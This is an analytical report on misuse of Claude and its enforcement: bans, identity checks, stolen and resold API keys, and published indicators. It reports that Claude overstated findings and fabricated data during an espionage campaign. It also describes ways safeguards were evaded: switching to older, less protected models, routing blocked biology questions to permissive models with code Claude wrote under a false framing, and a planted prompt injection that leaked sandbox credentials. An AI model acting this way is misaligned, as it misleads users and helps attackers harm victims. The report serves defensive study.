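The Zhipu case is more informative because it shows why the researchers switched models. The Chinese company's researchers wanted to make their own model, GLM 5.3, better at hacking. They turned public collections of known flaws into practice challenges and tried to collect a leading American model's solutions as training data. They started with Fable, but Anthropic reports that Fable's cyber safeguards degraded the results until they switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they judged less protected.

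So the safeguards probably changed what these researchers did. But Zhipu was collecting training data in bulk, which is unusually easy to disrupt. If a classifier blocks half of the solutions, the collection may no longer be worthwhile, whereas a criminal can keep trying and may need only one working exploit. Anthropic had also strengthened its defences against illicit distillation when it launched Fable 5, which may have contributed to the poor results.

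The move to other models probably also limited the benefit. Anthropic kept Fable's hacking skill out of the training data, but Zhipu got most of its solutions from another leading model, made by the other American company, and used Opus 4.6 mostly to grade them. Nobody has tested how much worse GLM 5.3 is at hacking than it would have been with Fable's answers, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

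It is unknown which safeguards the actors in the six cyber cases faced, because Anthropic does not give model versions or say which class of model each operation used. The automatic blocks began with Opus 4.7, about halfway through the period. The hacktivist GTG-50029 was active in the spring of 2026, so that campaign could have come before the change, after it, or both. The July help page covers only Opus and Sonnet, so actors who used Haiku may never have faced these blocks.

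Even a late operation could have run on an older model. Zhipu switched from Fable to Opus 4.6 in June at the earliest, so Opus 4.6 was still available at least seven weeks after its better-protected successor came out. The CVP's earlier list of covered models began with Opus 4.7, which suggests that Opus 4.6 never had the same blocks, though the July help page refers to Opus and Sonnet models in general. Attackers can avoid the newest safeguards by choosing an older model that is good enough for the job.

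Anthropic could check its own records to see whether the person behind each banned account stopped, rephrased the request, changed models or left for another provider after the first block. A simple comparison of accounts from before and after April 2026 would be less reliable, because the models and detectors changed at the same time as the blocks.

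## Banning accounts, preventing return and warning others

After a request is blocked, the person who sent it can reword it and try again. To remove that person, Anthropic has to find out which accounts they use and, if possible, who they are. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, which kept them unnoticed until the sustained attack triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, with Claude helping to analyse the data. During that time, investigators banned accounts as they found them and notified affected organisations.

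Anthropic could have waited and banned all the accounts at once. After a first ban, the operators know they've been noticed and may switch to accounts that investigators haven't found yet. But ten days is a long time to leave an attacker with a working account, when one ShinyHunters affiliate took over a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

### How an investigation begins

Anthropic has not disclosed how the six cyber investigations began, so the examples here come from the September report's propaganda and biology chapters. The same Threat Intelligence team handles these cases and the cyber ones.

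Some investigations start with a tip. OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform, which led to an account that was mass-producing political posts in Kenya, in batches of exactly 50. All Eyes on Wagner provided the tip about the radio station in the Central African Republic, and the group's reporting also independently confirmed who was involved. Users can send reports too, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes these reports and the company's own detection systems as the two pillars of its enforcement on the services that the EU law covers.

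Other investigations start with Anthropic's own detections, which exposed a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia and four accounts that were producing material for Russian state media. Investigators can also search without an alert. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

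One example began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The proposed work would have altered how well the virus spreads and evades the immune system. The classifier blocked every related exchange, but investigators followed up because the work was to take place at a military research institute. They uncovered a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers and disguised where its traffic came from.

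A blocked request for an exploit could lead to a similar discovery, but investigators can't follow up every block because such requests are common and often legitimate. They need a second reason to look, which in this case was the military institute. The ARiES score is one way to combine such reasons.

### Which accounts belong together

Investigators then look for other accounts that share something with the first, often infrastructure. In a Chinese operation that monitored dissidents, shared infrastructure led Anthropic to a second group of accounts, which it attributes to the same actor with high confidence. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites that looked independent, but all ran on a single hosting deployment, which tied them to one Claude account.

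Behaviour can be harder to change than infrastructure. A propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, but used a custom program that requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts in every batch. Iranian propagandists registered through VPNs (services that hide a user's location) and with foreign phone numbers, but gave themselves away by repeatedly naming their institutions and roles in conversation with Claude.

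A single shared trait may be weak evidence that two accounts are connected. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, one in 200 uses a particular VPN, and one in 100,000 sends requests in a particular unusual format (all invented figures). Then 50,000 accounts would share the VPN and 100 would share the format. If the two traits are independent, we would expect 10,000,000 × 1/200 × 1/100,000 = 0.5 accounts to have both by chance, so two accounts that share both are probably connected.

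The independence assumption can fail, though. Anthropic found one propagandist building a course to teach others a workflow. Students of such a course might send identical requests and use the VPN their teacher recommended, without working together. Users of a public attack framework could resemble each other in the same way.

Linking accounts can also lead investigators to ones that contain nothing forbidden. Of nine accounts associated with freelancers who built software for a Russian drone swarm, eight contained only ordinary freelance work. There is a case for banning all nine, because the freelancers could otherwise have moved the weapons work to one of the others. But if the link were wrong, an account's owner would struggle to understand the ban, since nothing in the account broke the rules.

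Anthropic can ban an account without identifying the person or organisation behind it, but attribution affects which governments it should warn and which other accounts it should look for. Attribution is often uncertain, and governments may dispute it. Anthropic has only medium confidence that the operator of the Chinese monitoring operation was a contractor and not a state body. It could not attribute a project on anti-torpedo weapons to any specific entity, but still banned the account. It linked the 2025 espionage campaign to a Chinese state-backed group with high confidence, and The Express Tribune reported that Beijing denied any involvement.

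### The ban and the appeal

Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of the usage policy, breaches of the terms of service and opening an account from an unsupported location as grounds for a ban. Location is often the easiest of these to establish. In two of the biological cases, researchers were working on toxins that could have become medicines or weapons, and Anthropic banned them for getting around its regional restrictions, so it didn't have to prove what they intended. The same rule would cover the operators of GTG-10007 if they were in Changsha, as Anthropic believes.

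Anthropic may also warn users before it bans them. For API customers, warnings depend on the level of violations across the whole account, which suits a company whose own customers commit the violations. Banned users can still log in to appeal, delete the account or export their data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. That restriction would have little effect on Claude Code users, because most of their files are already on their own computers.

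Total bans have risen steeply. Anthropic published the newest figures on its Transparency Hub in July (Anthropic, 2026). The figures for the second half of 2025 come from the January edition (Anthropic, 2026), and those for the first half come from Anthropic (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
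| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

These totals cover every kind of violation and don't count hacking separately, so they can't show whether cyber misuse grew. An average of 63,000 bans a day means software must make nearly all of these decisions. The investigations in the September report are a tiny and unusual part of enforcement.

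Bans rose about eightfold between the last two periods, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic still reversed only about 0.4% of bans, or 42,000. That is the error rate only if every other ban was correct. If the bans nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. The true number is probably much closer to 42,000, because someone with thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. But some innocent people give up, and some appeals may still have been waiting for a decision, so 42,000 is more likely to be too low than too high.

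### What Anthropic did in each cyber case

Only two of the six cyber case studies describe a ban. The table shows what Anthropic reports for each case, with a blank where the case study gives no information. Two of the actors are new here: GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked AI companies, and GTG-50021, a group that sold fake access to Claude and stole its customers' credentials.

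| Actor | Accounts | Added detection | People and organisations contacted | Published indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | | | | Technical traces, including names of malware |
| GTG-50014, ShinyHunters affiliates | Banned | Measures to detect and disrupt future misuse by the same actors | Victims, government authorities and industry partners | Places where stolen data went, Telegram groups, network addresses |
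| GTG-10007, exploit researchers | Banned | Extra monitoring to find and ban related activity | | |
| GTG-50020, attacks on AI companies | | | | Network addresses |
| GTG-50021, fake reseller | | | | Technical traces |
| GTG-50029, hacktivist | | | | Network addresses, domains and services |

Despite the blanks, the introduction to the cyber chapter states that in every case Anthropic disrupted the activity, strengthened its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Such a general claim is hard to check, and "where appropriate" could exclude a lot.

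The missing information about GTG-10007 is the most troubling. Banning the group's accounts would not fix the products it had learned to exploit. The most useful warning would have gone to the makers of those products, who could have fixed the flaws for every customer. Anthropic may well have told them, since they might count as "industry partners". It could also have had a good reason for not publishing details, since describing an unfixed flaw helps other attackers.

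Anthropic worked with victims of the ShinyHunters affiliates to help repair the damage. For companies that the affiliates had already broken into, this probably mattered more than the bans. The affiliates created new credentials inside victims' systems to keep their access if the stolen ones were changed. A company that replaced only the stolen credentials could still have had an intruder. GTG-50029 tampered with one victim's backups, so restoring them would have brought the infection back.

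### Coming back after a ban

The biology platform is the clearest example of an actor returning. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told governments and the other affected AI companies. The operator was back within days. The platform's customers also kept reaching Claude through partner services with zero data retention, so Anthropic had little to examine.

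The developer then adapted the platform to Claude's refusals by sending sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. A test run before each release failed if such a question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. The safeguards had worked in the sense that the platform now kept its riskiest questions away from Claude, but the researchers could still get answers elsewhere. The chikungunya work advanced, and Claude helped edit its written results.

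The new activity after the return clarified what investigators had found the first time. A provider that recognises a returning actor also learns how the actor has adapted, but it can't safely rely on this because it may recognise only careless actors.

When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts used by Alibaba's operators, they quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so several organisations were evidently using the same proxy networks. Banning a shared account may disrupt more than one of them, but the sharing also makes it harder to work out which organisation sent which requests.

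In a large pool, each account can look unremarkable. Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. Each account averaged about 56 requests, or fewer than six a day, which is light use even for one person. Banning any one of them would have removed about 0.02% of the network, which is why Anthropic prefers to act against a whole network at once. Alibaba used its accounts much more heavily. At the peak, more than 3,500 of them handled nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or around 860 each.

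After a ban, Anthropic adds detections for the actor's habits, which it calls behavioural signatures. It expected the Bangladeshi propagandist to open new accounts and built detections to find them. An actor can evade this kind of detection by changing the habit, but has to guess which habit gave them away. GTG-10007 would have had more to change than most, because its agents depended on saved memory and custom skills that investigators could recognise in a new account. Anthropic mentions only "additional monitoring" for this group, so it is unknown whether it searches for the saved memory and skills.

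### What keeps running without Claude

A ban may come too late even if nobody evades it. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service that covers roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs on local models in the service's facilities. Anthropic banned the consultant and stopped the design work that depended on Claude, but acknowledges that the ban does not affect the deployed product. A weapons group in Yemen had also built simulation tools that work offline.

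Many products of the cyber operations would also survive a ban. GTG-10007 keeps its collection of exploits, and the hacktivist keeps the search engine Claude helped build, which looks up members of a political movement by name. The Russian group's existing malware can run without Claude. But the group's process for rebuilding the malware relies on a model, so each version would become easier to block over time unless the group found another way to replace it.

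How much a ban achieves depends on how much of the attacker's remaining work needs a model. An affiliate who relies on Claude to make sense of each new victim's systems immediately loses a lot, while someone who only wanted a single piece of malware and already has it loses almost nothing. Bans should therefore work best against the more autonomous operations, at least until the actor finds a new account or another company's model.

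### Identity checks

A ban works better if the user can't easily open another account. Anthropic began asking some users for government identification in April 2026. Its systems can now trigger this check when they detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail it. OpenAI may also deactivate the accounts of users who don't complete a required check.

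According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company accepts only physical identity documents, not scans, photocopies or digital IDs. As in the Cyber Verification Program, users may also have to take a live selfie. These checks are much stricter than requiring a phone number, which the Iranian propagandists got around by using foreign numbers.

The cost of passing identity checks depends mainly on how many accounts an actor needs. If a usable document and a person willing to show their face cost $30 (an invented price), replacing a network the size of Moonshot's would cost about $160,000 each time Anthropic banned it. A large company could afford that, but finding thousands of willing people would be harder. A lone criminal who needs one account would pay $30. Identity checks are therefore most effective against resellers and bulk collection, and do comparatively little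 to stop a single determined hacker. They also don't directly prevent the use of stolen keys, because the keys' owners might pass the check.

Criminals already know how to beat such identity checks on other services. GTG-50020 automated the identity steps on exchanges and marketplaces and stored the verified accounts for later. In a separate scheme, the actor lured people to lookalike pages where they completed a genuine check, then took over their verified sessions. Anthropic doesn't report that either method worked on Claude. A live selfie would make the first method harder, but it offers less protection against the second, because a real person with a real document completes the check.

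Identity checks make honest users give up some privacy, and sometimes they lose access too. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users worried about what would happen to their data. Anthropic says it won't train models on the data. Its contractor, Persona Identities, holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. This arrangement limits the number of copies, but users have to trust a second company.

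A check can also fail because of a blurry photo or an expired card. Users get several attempts and can then ask for help, but someone whose only current ID is on their phone may have no way to pass. A passport proves citizenship but not location, so a Russian living in Berlin and a Russian using a VPN in Moscow could submit the same kind of document.

### Published indicators

An indicator of compromise is a technical trace, such as a domain or file name, that defenders can use to recognise an attacker. Anthropic published indicators for five of the six cyber actors, whereas its November 2025 report on the espionage campaign had none.

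Defenders can use the listed addresses in two ways. They can block future connections to an address, which works until the attacker moves to another server. This may not take long, since a rented server is cheap to replace. Defenders can also search old logs for the same address. If a company kept its logs, it might discover an earlier break-in this way, even if the attacker abandoned the server months ago.

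Some traces are harder to replace than others. The French advertising agency could register new domains for its fake news sites fairly easily, but it would have to rebuild the hosting behind all 70 sites to remove their shared deployment identifier. An identifier like this therefore stays useful to defenders for longer than a list of the domains.

Publication can also harm bystanders. Cloud companies reassign addresses, and many unrelated customers may share one VPN exit, so a defender who blocks every listed address indefinitely will eventually block innocent people. In one surveillance case, Anthropic published the hashtags that an actor's software was tracking, with a note that they do not identify the actor. A reader who missed the note could mistake the people being watched for the actor.

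Private sharing avoids some of these problems. In the dating-app case, Anthropic published domains and network details, but privately gave Apple and Google the publisher identities and the tricks the apps used to pass store review. The two companies could act on that information, and other scammers didn't get a description of the tricks. But a smaller app store or an outside security firm wouldn't have received the information either.

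## Stolen keys and resold access

A ban removes an account that an attacker opened, but a stolen API key belongs to an honest customer's account. Banning that account would cut off the victim while the thief moved on to another key.

A stolen key gives a thief what Anthropic calls loot, compute and cover. The thief can sell the key, run attacks at the owner's expense, and hide behind the owner's name. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims who lost hundreds of thousands of dollars to fraudulent cloud bills, and underground markets that trade in AI credentials. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) cites Google's figure of more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day.

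Anthropic stresses that the attackers took these keys from customers' systems and never broke into its own. That fits its account of criminals continually searching apps, websites, chatbots and public code for exposed keys. But an owner can also lose a key through someone else's mistake, as when the ShinyHunters affiliates took some victims' keys from the victims' software suppliers. Anthropic also bears some responsibility, because a traditional API key is designed to work for anyone who holds it.

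Software that connects to several AI providers is an especially good place to steal keys. LiteLLM, for example, lets a company send requests to many models through one gateway, which may hold a key for each provider. Anthropic saw several actors trick AI services that used LiteLLM into revealing their keys. In a separate incident in March 2026, malicious code in LiteLLM exposed credentials at more than 2,500 organisations, according to the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-written summary.

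### The hacktivist who ran on other people's keys

GTG-50029 was a lone French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, think tanks, media organisations and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. The hacktivist built a scanner that searched public containers (packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run) for keys and checked which ones worked. Another program then spread the hacktivist's requests across the working keys.

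Spreading requests across several keys makes them much harder to notice. Suppose the hacktivist sent 1,000 requests a day and each key's owner normally sent 500 (invented figures). On a single key, usage would triple. Across 20 keys, each would get 50 extra requests, a 10% rise that its owner could easily mistake for a busy day. Anthropic doesn't report how many keys the hacktivist used.

The hacktivist got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. Claude helped develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. Agents also copied about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. At a media outlet, the hacktivist planted a script that profiled thousands of visitors' browsers and used it to look for editorial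 staff's logins.

Anthropic estimates that the hacktivist took 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases. The databases included details of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from minors. The hacktivist combined stolen material with tens of millions of rows from other breaches, including national health identifiers, to build the search engine for looking up members of a political movement.

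One person did all of this, but Anthropic can't show how much of it depended on the stolen keys. The hacktivist might have done the same with a paid account. That account would have needed a means of payment, though, and Anthropic could have blocked it from Claude with one ban.

### Keys taken during an attack

The ShinyHunters affiliates came across AI keys while stealing other data. They used one victim's key for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity platform, and continue attacking a nonprofit they had already breached. frkoo also kept developing the shop for stolen payment cards. Anthropic's account suggests that more than one affiliate may have used the key, so even a careful investigator could have mistaken their activity for one person's.

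GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, deliberately targeted AI companies. The actor had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial technology platforms, in one case taking about 26 gigabytes of data and seeking $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. The actor then planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's evaluation sandbox, an isolated system for running automated tests. The instructions made the sandbox expose its credentials, including the vendor's keys for several AI providers.

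The actor's attacks switched automatically to the stolen keys and continued against the vendor and unrelated targets. A follow-up campaign used similar techniques against roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Anthropic doesn't report how many of those attacks succeeded.

The actor never gained access to the unreleased Claude model they were after, which is reassuring about its protection. They did obtain working keys for public models, and those were enough to continue the attacks.

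Evaluators are attractive targets because AI companies often give them early access. In a separate incident, attackers stole an API key from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. One of its researchers had accidentally exposed the key in March through an app on a personal cloud server. They used about $600,000 worth of credits, according to The Stack. The key belonged to METR's account for public models, and METR found no evidence that the attackers had reached sensitive information, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*.

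### How the resale market works

Many thieves sell the keys they steal to brokers rather than use them. The brokers supply resellers, who rotate through the keys until each one's allowance runs out. Matt Lenhard, a software engineer who encountered this fraud while working on an AI gateway, studied the Chinese part of the market in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (2026). He found that the ten cheapest of 49 relays sold access at median discounts of 94% to 98%.

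One package offered Claude usage officially priced at $3,333 for 425 yuan. At seven yuan to the dollar, that is about $60, or less than two cents per dollar of usage. (Lenhard gives a rate of 13 cents, but the figures work out to 0.13 yuan.) A reseller paying full price would lose almost all of it on each sale, so the access must come from a much cheaper source. Possible sources are stolen keys, free credits from mass-produced accounts, stolen cards, and flat-rate subscriptions shared among many people.

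GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised cheap Claude access but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

Anthropic describes a similar scheme in which fake AI services gave visitors malicious copies of tools such as Claude Code. The software stayed on the victim's computer and also stole the new session when the victim logged in after a reset, so replacing a key doesn't help for long while the owner's computer is still infected.

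GTG-50021's shop would have been hard to find from Claude traffic because its customers' requests went elsewhere. Anthropic could see stolen accounts when other people used them, but banning those accounts wouldn't close the shop. That would take action by hosting companies, payment services or the police. Feldman (2026) argues in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that the US government already has the tools to pursue resellers who illegally sell access to China.

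Resold access is also contributing to attacks outside Anthropic's six cases. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, the NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." It added that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness.

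The NCSC's wording groups open models with resellers, so it doesn't show how many attackers bought resold access. It does suggest that attackers could still use open models if every reseller were closed. But criminals evidently value access to commercial models. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found an autonomous hacking tool, sold on criminal forums, that used stolen AI keys.

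### Telling the owner from the thief

Anthropic doesn't describe how it recognises a stolen key. The signals below are inferences from the way the API works and from these cases.

| Signal | What would suggest theft | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | A sudden, very large increase | The owner has launched a new product |
| Network address | Requests from an unfamiliar place while the usual ones continue | The owner has added another cloud server |
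| Standing instructions | Requests without the text that the owner's product always adds | A developer is testing with the same key |
| Model and tools | A simple chatbot's key starts running a powerful coding agent | The company has adopted a coding agent |
| Testing of keys | One address tries keys from many unrelated owners | A security company is looking for leaked keys |
| Shared work | Keys from unrelated owners work on the same target | The owners have hired the same contractor |

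Spending is easy to measure, and it is sometimes enough to reveal a stolen key. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that thieves used one Google Gemini key to run up $82,000 in charges in two days, against a normal monthly bill of $180. The daily rate rose from about $6 to $41,000, or roughly 6,800 times. The usual figure of about 455 times is lower because it compares two days of charges with a month's. The key belonged to a team of three developers in Mexico, who could hardly have generated that much use themselves.

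METR, by contrast, runs large evaluations and was used to strange errors and usage limits, so the signs of theft didn't stand out. It also had free access to the models, so it received no alarming bill. A provider that relied on spending to detect theft would protect small customers fairly well but could miss a thief using a large customer's key.

Comparing different customers' keys is probably the best way to catch someone like GTG-50029. A 10% rise in one key's use means little, but it would be very strange if 20 unrelated businesses' keys were all being used to work on the same political party's website. Customers see only their own use, so only the provider can make this comparison, if it has kept enough of the requests.

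The ShinyHunters and GTG-50020 cases offer another clue, because attackers who switch to a new key bring their targets, stolen passwords and notes with them. If that material appears under another customer's key, the provider can be fairly confident that the same operation is continuing. It also has reason to check both keys, since the first may have been stolen too.

### Revoke the key or keep watching

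When these signals make theft likely but not certain, the provider has to decide whether to revoke the key immediately. Revoking it stops the thief from using it, but also stops the owner's product from working. If the provider waits, it may find other stolen keys and identify the victims, but the thief may attack more victims in the meantime.

The right choice depends on the probability of theft, p, and the cost of each mistake. Suppose revoking a key without warning costs its owner $2,000 (an invented figure). The owner loses this money whether or not there is a thief, because the product stops either way. A thief who runs up $100,000 a day costs the owner about $4,200 an hour. If the provider counts only those charges, revoking is better than waiting another hour when:

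4,200p > 2,000, or p > 48%

But the thief may also be attacking other organisations. If their losses bring the total to $20,000 an hour (also invented), the provider should revoke the key when:

20,000p > 2,000, or p > 10%

A provider that considers only its customer's bill will therefore wait for much stronger evidence than one that also considers the thief's other victims. Waiting also suits the provider commercially, because a customer interrupted by mistake may complain or leave. The French retail chain could not complain, because it did not know the attack was running on someone else's Claude account.

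Asking the owner can be better than either choice, partly because a warning lets the owner create a new key before the old one stops working. If the provider can reach the owner in 15 minutes, the expected cost of waiting is $5,000p, which is less than $2,000 when p is below 40%. Above 40%, it is better to revoke the key first and call afterwards. These thresholds depend on invented costs, and a hospital's key might justify a much higher threshold than a hobbyist's.

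The provider could take less drastic steps, such as temporarily limiting spending, refusing requests from the unfamiliar address, or blocking coding tools on a key previously used only for a chatbot. These steps would let most of the owner's requests through while investigators kept looking for related keys, but they could also alert the thief. Watching for days to learn more would be hard to justify if the thief were already inside a victim's network.

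### Keys that expire and logins that are harder to steal

Anthropic advises organisations to protect AI keys as carefully as any other credential for their live systems. A more reliable remedy is to stop using permanent keys. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) introduced an alternative in June, which works like this:

1. An administrator links a program's existing identity, for example on Amazon's cloud or GitHub, to an account on the Claude platform that belongs only to that program.
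2. When the program needs Claude, it presents a signed token that proves its identity.
3. The Claude platform checks the signature and the administrator's rules.
4. The program receives a temporary token with limited permissions.
5. The platform records each request under that program's name.

Expiring credentials would have disrupted much of what the attackers did. A key left in a public container may work for years, but a temporary token would probably have expired before GTG-50029's scanner found it. Even with a seven-day limit on keys, the ShinyHunters affiliates would have had to find at least three to continue for three weeks.

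Giving each program its own identity would also make theft easier to notice, because a change in what one program does would stand out. When a company uses one key for its chatbot, its programmers and its nightly reports, almost any request could look normal.

Temporary tokens don't remove the risk. A three-hour intrusion can finish long before a seven-day key expires, and someone who controls the program may be able to keep requesting new tokens. GTG-50020's sandbox attack might therefore still have worked for a while, though the access would have ended soon after the vendor repaired the sandbox. Permanent keys also keep working after a company switches to temporary tokens, so it remains exposed if it forgets to delete an old key.

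People's logins also need better protection. A thief can trick someone into typing a password and a one-time code into a fake page. A hardware-backed passkey stays on a physical device, so a thief can't copy it remotely in the same way, as SecurityBrief US explains. OpenAI has begun requiring physical security keys for its most capable cyber models. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes these logins, says they make compromised accounts harder to resell. They offer less protection against GTG-50021's malware, which could steal a session after the user had logged in.

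From 15 December 2026, members of Defense Access, the lowest tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, will need a login method that resists phishing and will no longer be able to use API keys with the program. Until then, any form of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) is enough, and members may use keys that expire within seven days.

The two higher tiers already require phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices and background checks, but their rules for API keys are less clear. Anthropic tells members in one part of its help page to replace keys every seven days, but says in another that they must turn keys off. Perhaps the seven-day rule covers an organisation's other keys, and the requirement to turn keys off covers only the workspaces with special access.

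Anthropic can enforce some of the requirements itself, because a workspace in its developer console stays inactive until its key settings meet the rules. For others, such as background checks, it relies on what the organisation tells it. The deadline may not apply to every verified user at once, because Anthropic wrote in October that existing members would keep their access under their old terms.

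Anthropic has good reason to start with verified users, because a thief with one of their credentials could get help that the classifiers would otherwise block. But the new rules don't apply to ordinary customers, who can still put a permanent key in a public container.

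## What outsiders can confirm

Nearly everything known about the six operations comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used. The company holds the logs, ran the investigations and chose which cases to publish. Security researchers had already objected to this in November 2025, when Anthropic described GTG-1002, the Chinese state-sponsored group behind the September 2025 espionage campaign.

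### The dispute over GTG-1002

Anthropic reported that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its investigators confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If a handful means three to six, the group got into 10% to 20% of its targets. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People did the rest, mostly choosing targets and approving steps such as the move from scanning to exploitation.

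Anthropic based its 80–90% estimate on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but it didn't define a unit of work, and the result depends heavily on the unit. In Anthropic's example break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, so the human's share of the time was between about 1% and 14%. If Claude ran 2,000 commands while the operator made 20 decisions (invented figures), the human's share of the actions would be 1%. Weighting those actions by importance would make the human's share much larger, because the operator picked the victim. The estimate is therefore partly a judgement, and another analyst with the same logs could reach a different one.

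Several researchers didn't believe the announcement. Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he doubted the attackers could get more out of AI models than everyone else could. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, the sceptics agreed that AI speeds up jobs such as reverse engineering, but in their experience agents couldn't yet finish multi-step tasks without human input. They also thought agents were only slightly better at automating attacks than hacking tools that had existed for decades.

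The argument about what agents can do has quickly become outdated. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5, with its safeguards off, could turn known Firefox crashes into complete exploits in about half of its attempts. But that result doesn't establish what an older Claude model did in September 2025.

Anthropic itself supplied better evidence for the sceptics when it reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. For example, Claude claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

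Claude's false findings are a problem for investigators as well as attackers, because both read the same text. Claude's report of a successful break-in doesn't prove there was one, so someone has to check with the victim or find other evidence. Two groups in the September 2026 report took steps to deal with false findings. GTG-10007 instructed its agents to require evidence when they looked for flaws, and GTG-50020's workflow retested each finding for working access before adding it to a report.

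Anthropic and its critics largely agreed about the tools. The researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here", and Anthropic agreed that they relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing software. Anthropic thought the coordination was new, while the critics pointed out that defenders already know how to deal with familiar tools. The low success rate fits the critics' view, but Anthropic interrupted the campaign, so nobody knows how many more targets the attackers would have breached.

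Beaumont also objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. A security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called the report "90% Flex 10% Value" for the same reason. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator who had raised the alarm that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules written in their favour.

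LeCun, who worked for a competitor, made an accusation about Anthropic's motives, which does not show that the report is false. The missing indicators were a more serious problem, because without them no organisation could search its own logs for the group. GTG-1002 used little malware of its own, so Anthropic may have had few distinctive files to publish, but it could presumably have listed some network addresses.

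### What the 2026 indicators make possible

The September 2026 report includes indicators for every cyber actor except GTG-10007. It also includes several aliases and the names of the Russian group's malware. Martin writes that security experts have largely applauded the report, and contrasts its indicators and detailed case studies with similar reporting from OpenAI.

Anthropic also doesn't name the security product in which GTG-10007 found several previously unknown flaws. Outsiders therefore can't confirm one of the most alarming claims in the cyber chapter, and the product's other customers can't tell whether it concerns them.

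An indicator can confirm only part of a case. A company that finds one of the published addresses in its logs has good reason to suspect that the attacker contacted its systems. But the company can't tell from the logs whether a person or Claude chose the commands, because a command looks the same either way.

ReversingLabs had its own samples of the Russian group's malware, so Anthropic isn't the only source for the malware's existence, but the samples didn't show whether AI had produced them. Outside confirmation may be harder in the criminal cases, because a victim that announced a match with the report would also be disclosing a breach.

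### Microsoft and the hotel Wi-Fi campaign

The best outside evidence concerns the Russian group's attacks on hotel guests. When a guest joins a hotel's Wi-Fi, a gateway usually shows a sign-in page and gives the guest's device the address of each website. The attackers changed the DNS records that hold these addresses, so guests' traffic went to servers the attackers controlled. Some guests then saw fake software updates or phishing pages.

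Two companies described the campaign before Anthropic did. In *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi* (23 July), Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues at the security company ReliaQuest reported compromised gateways in several US cities, India and Saudi Arabia. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026), published on 31 July, analysed the malware and attributed the campaign to part of Midnight Blizzard.

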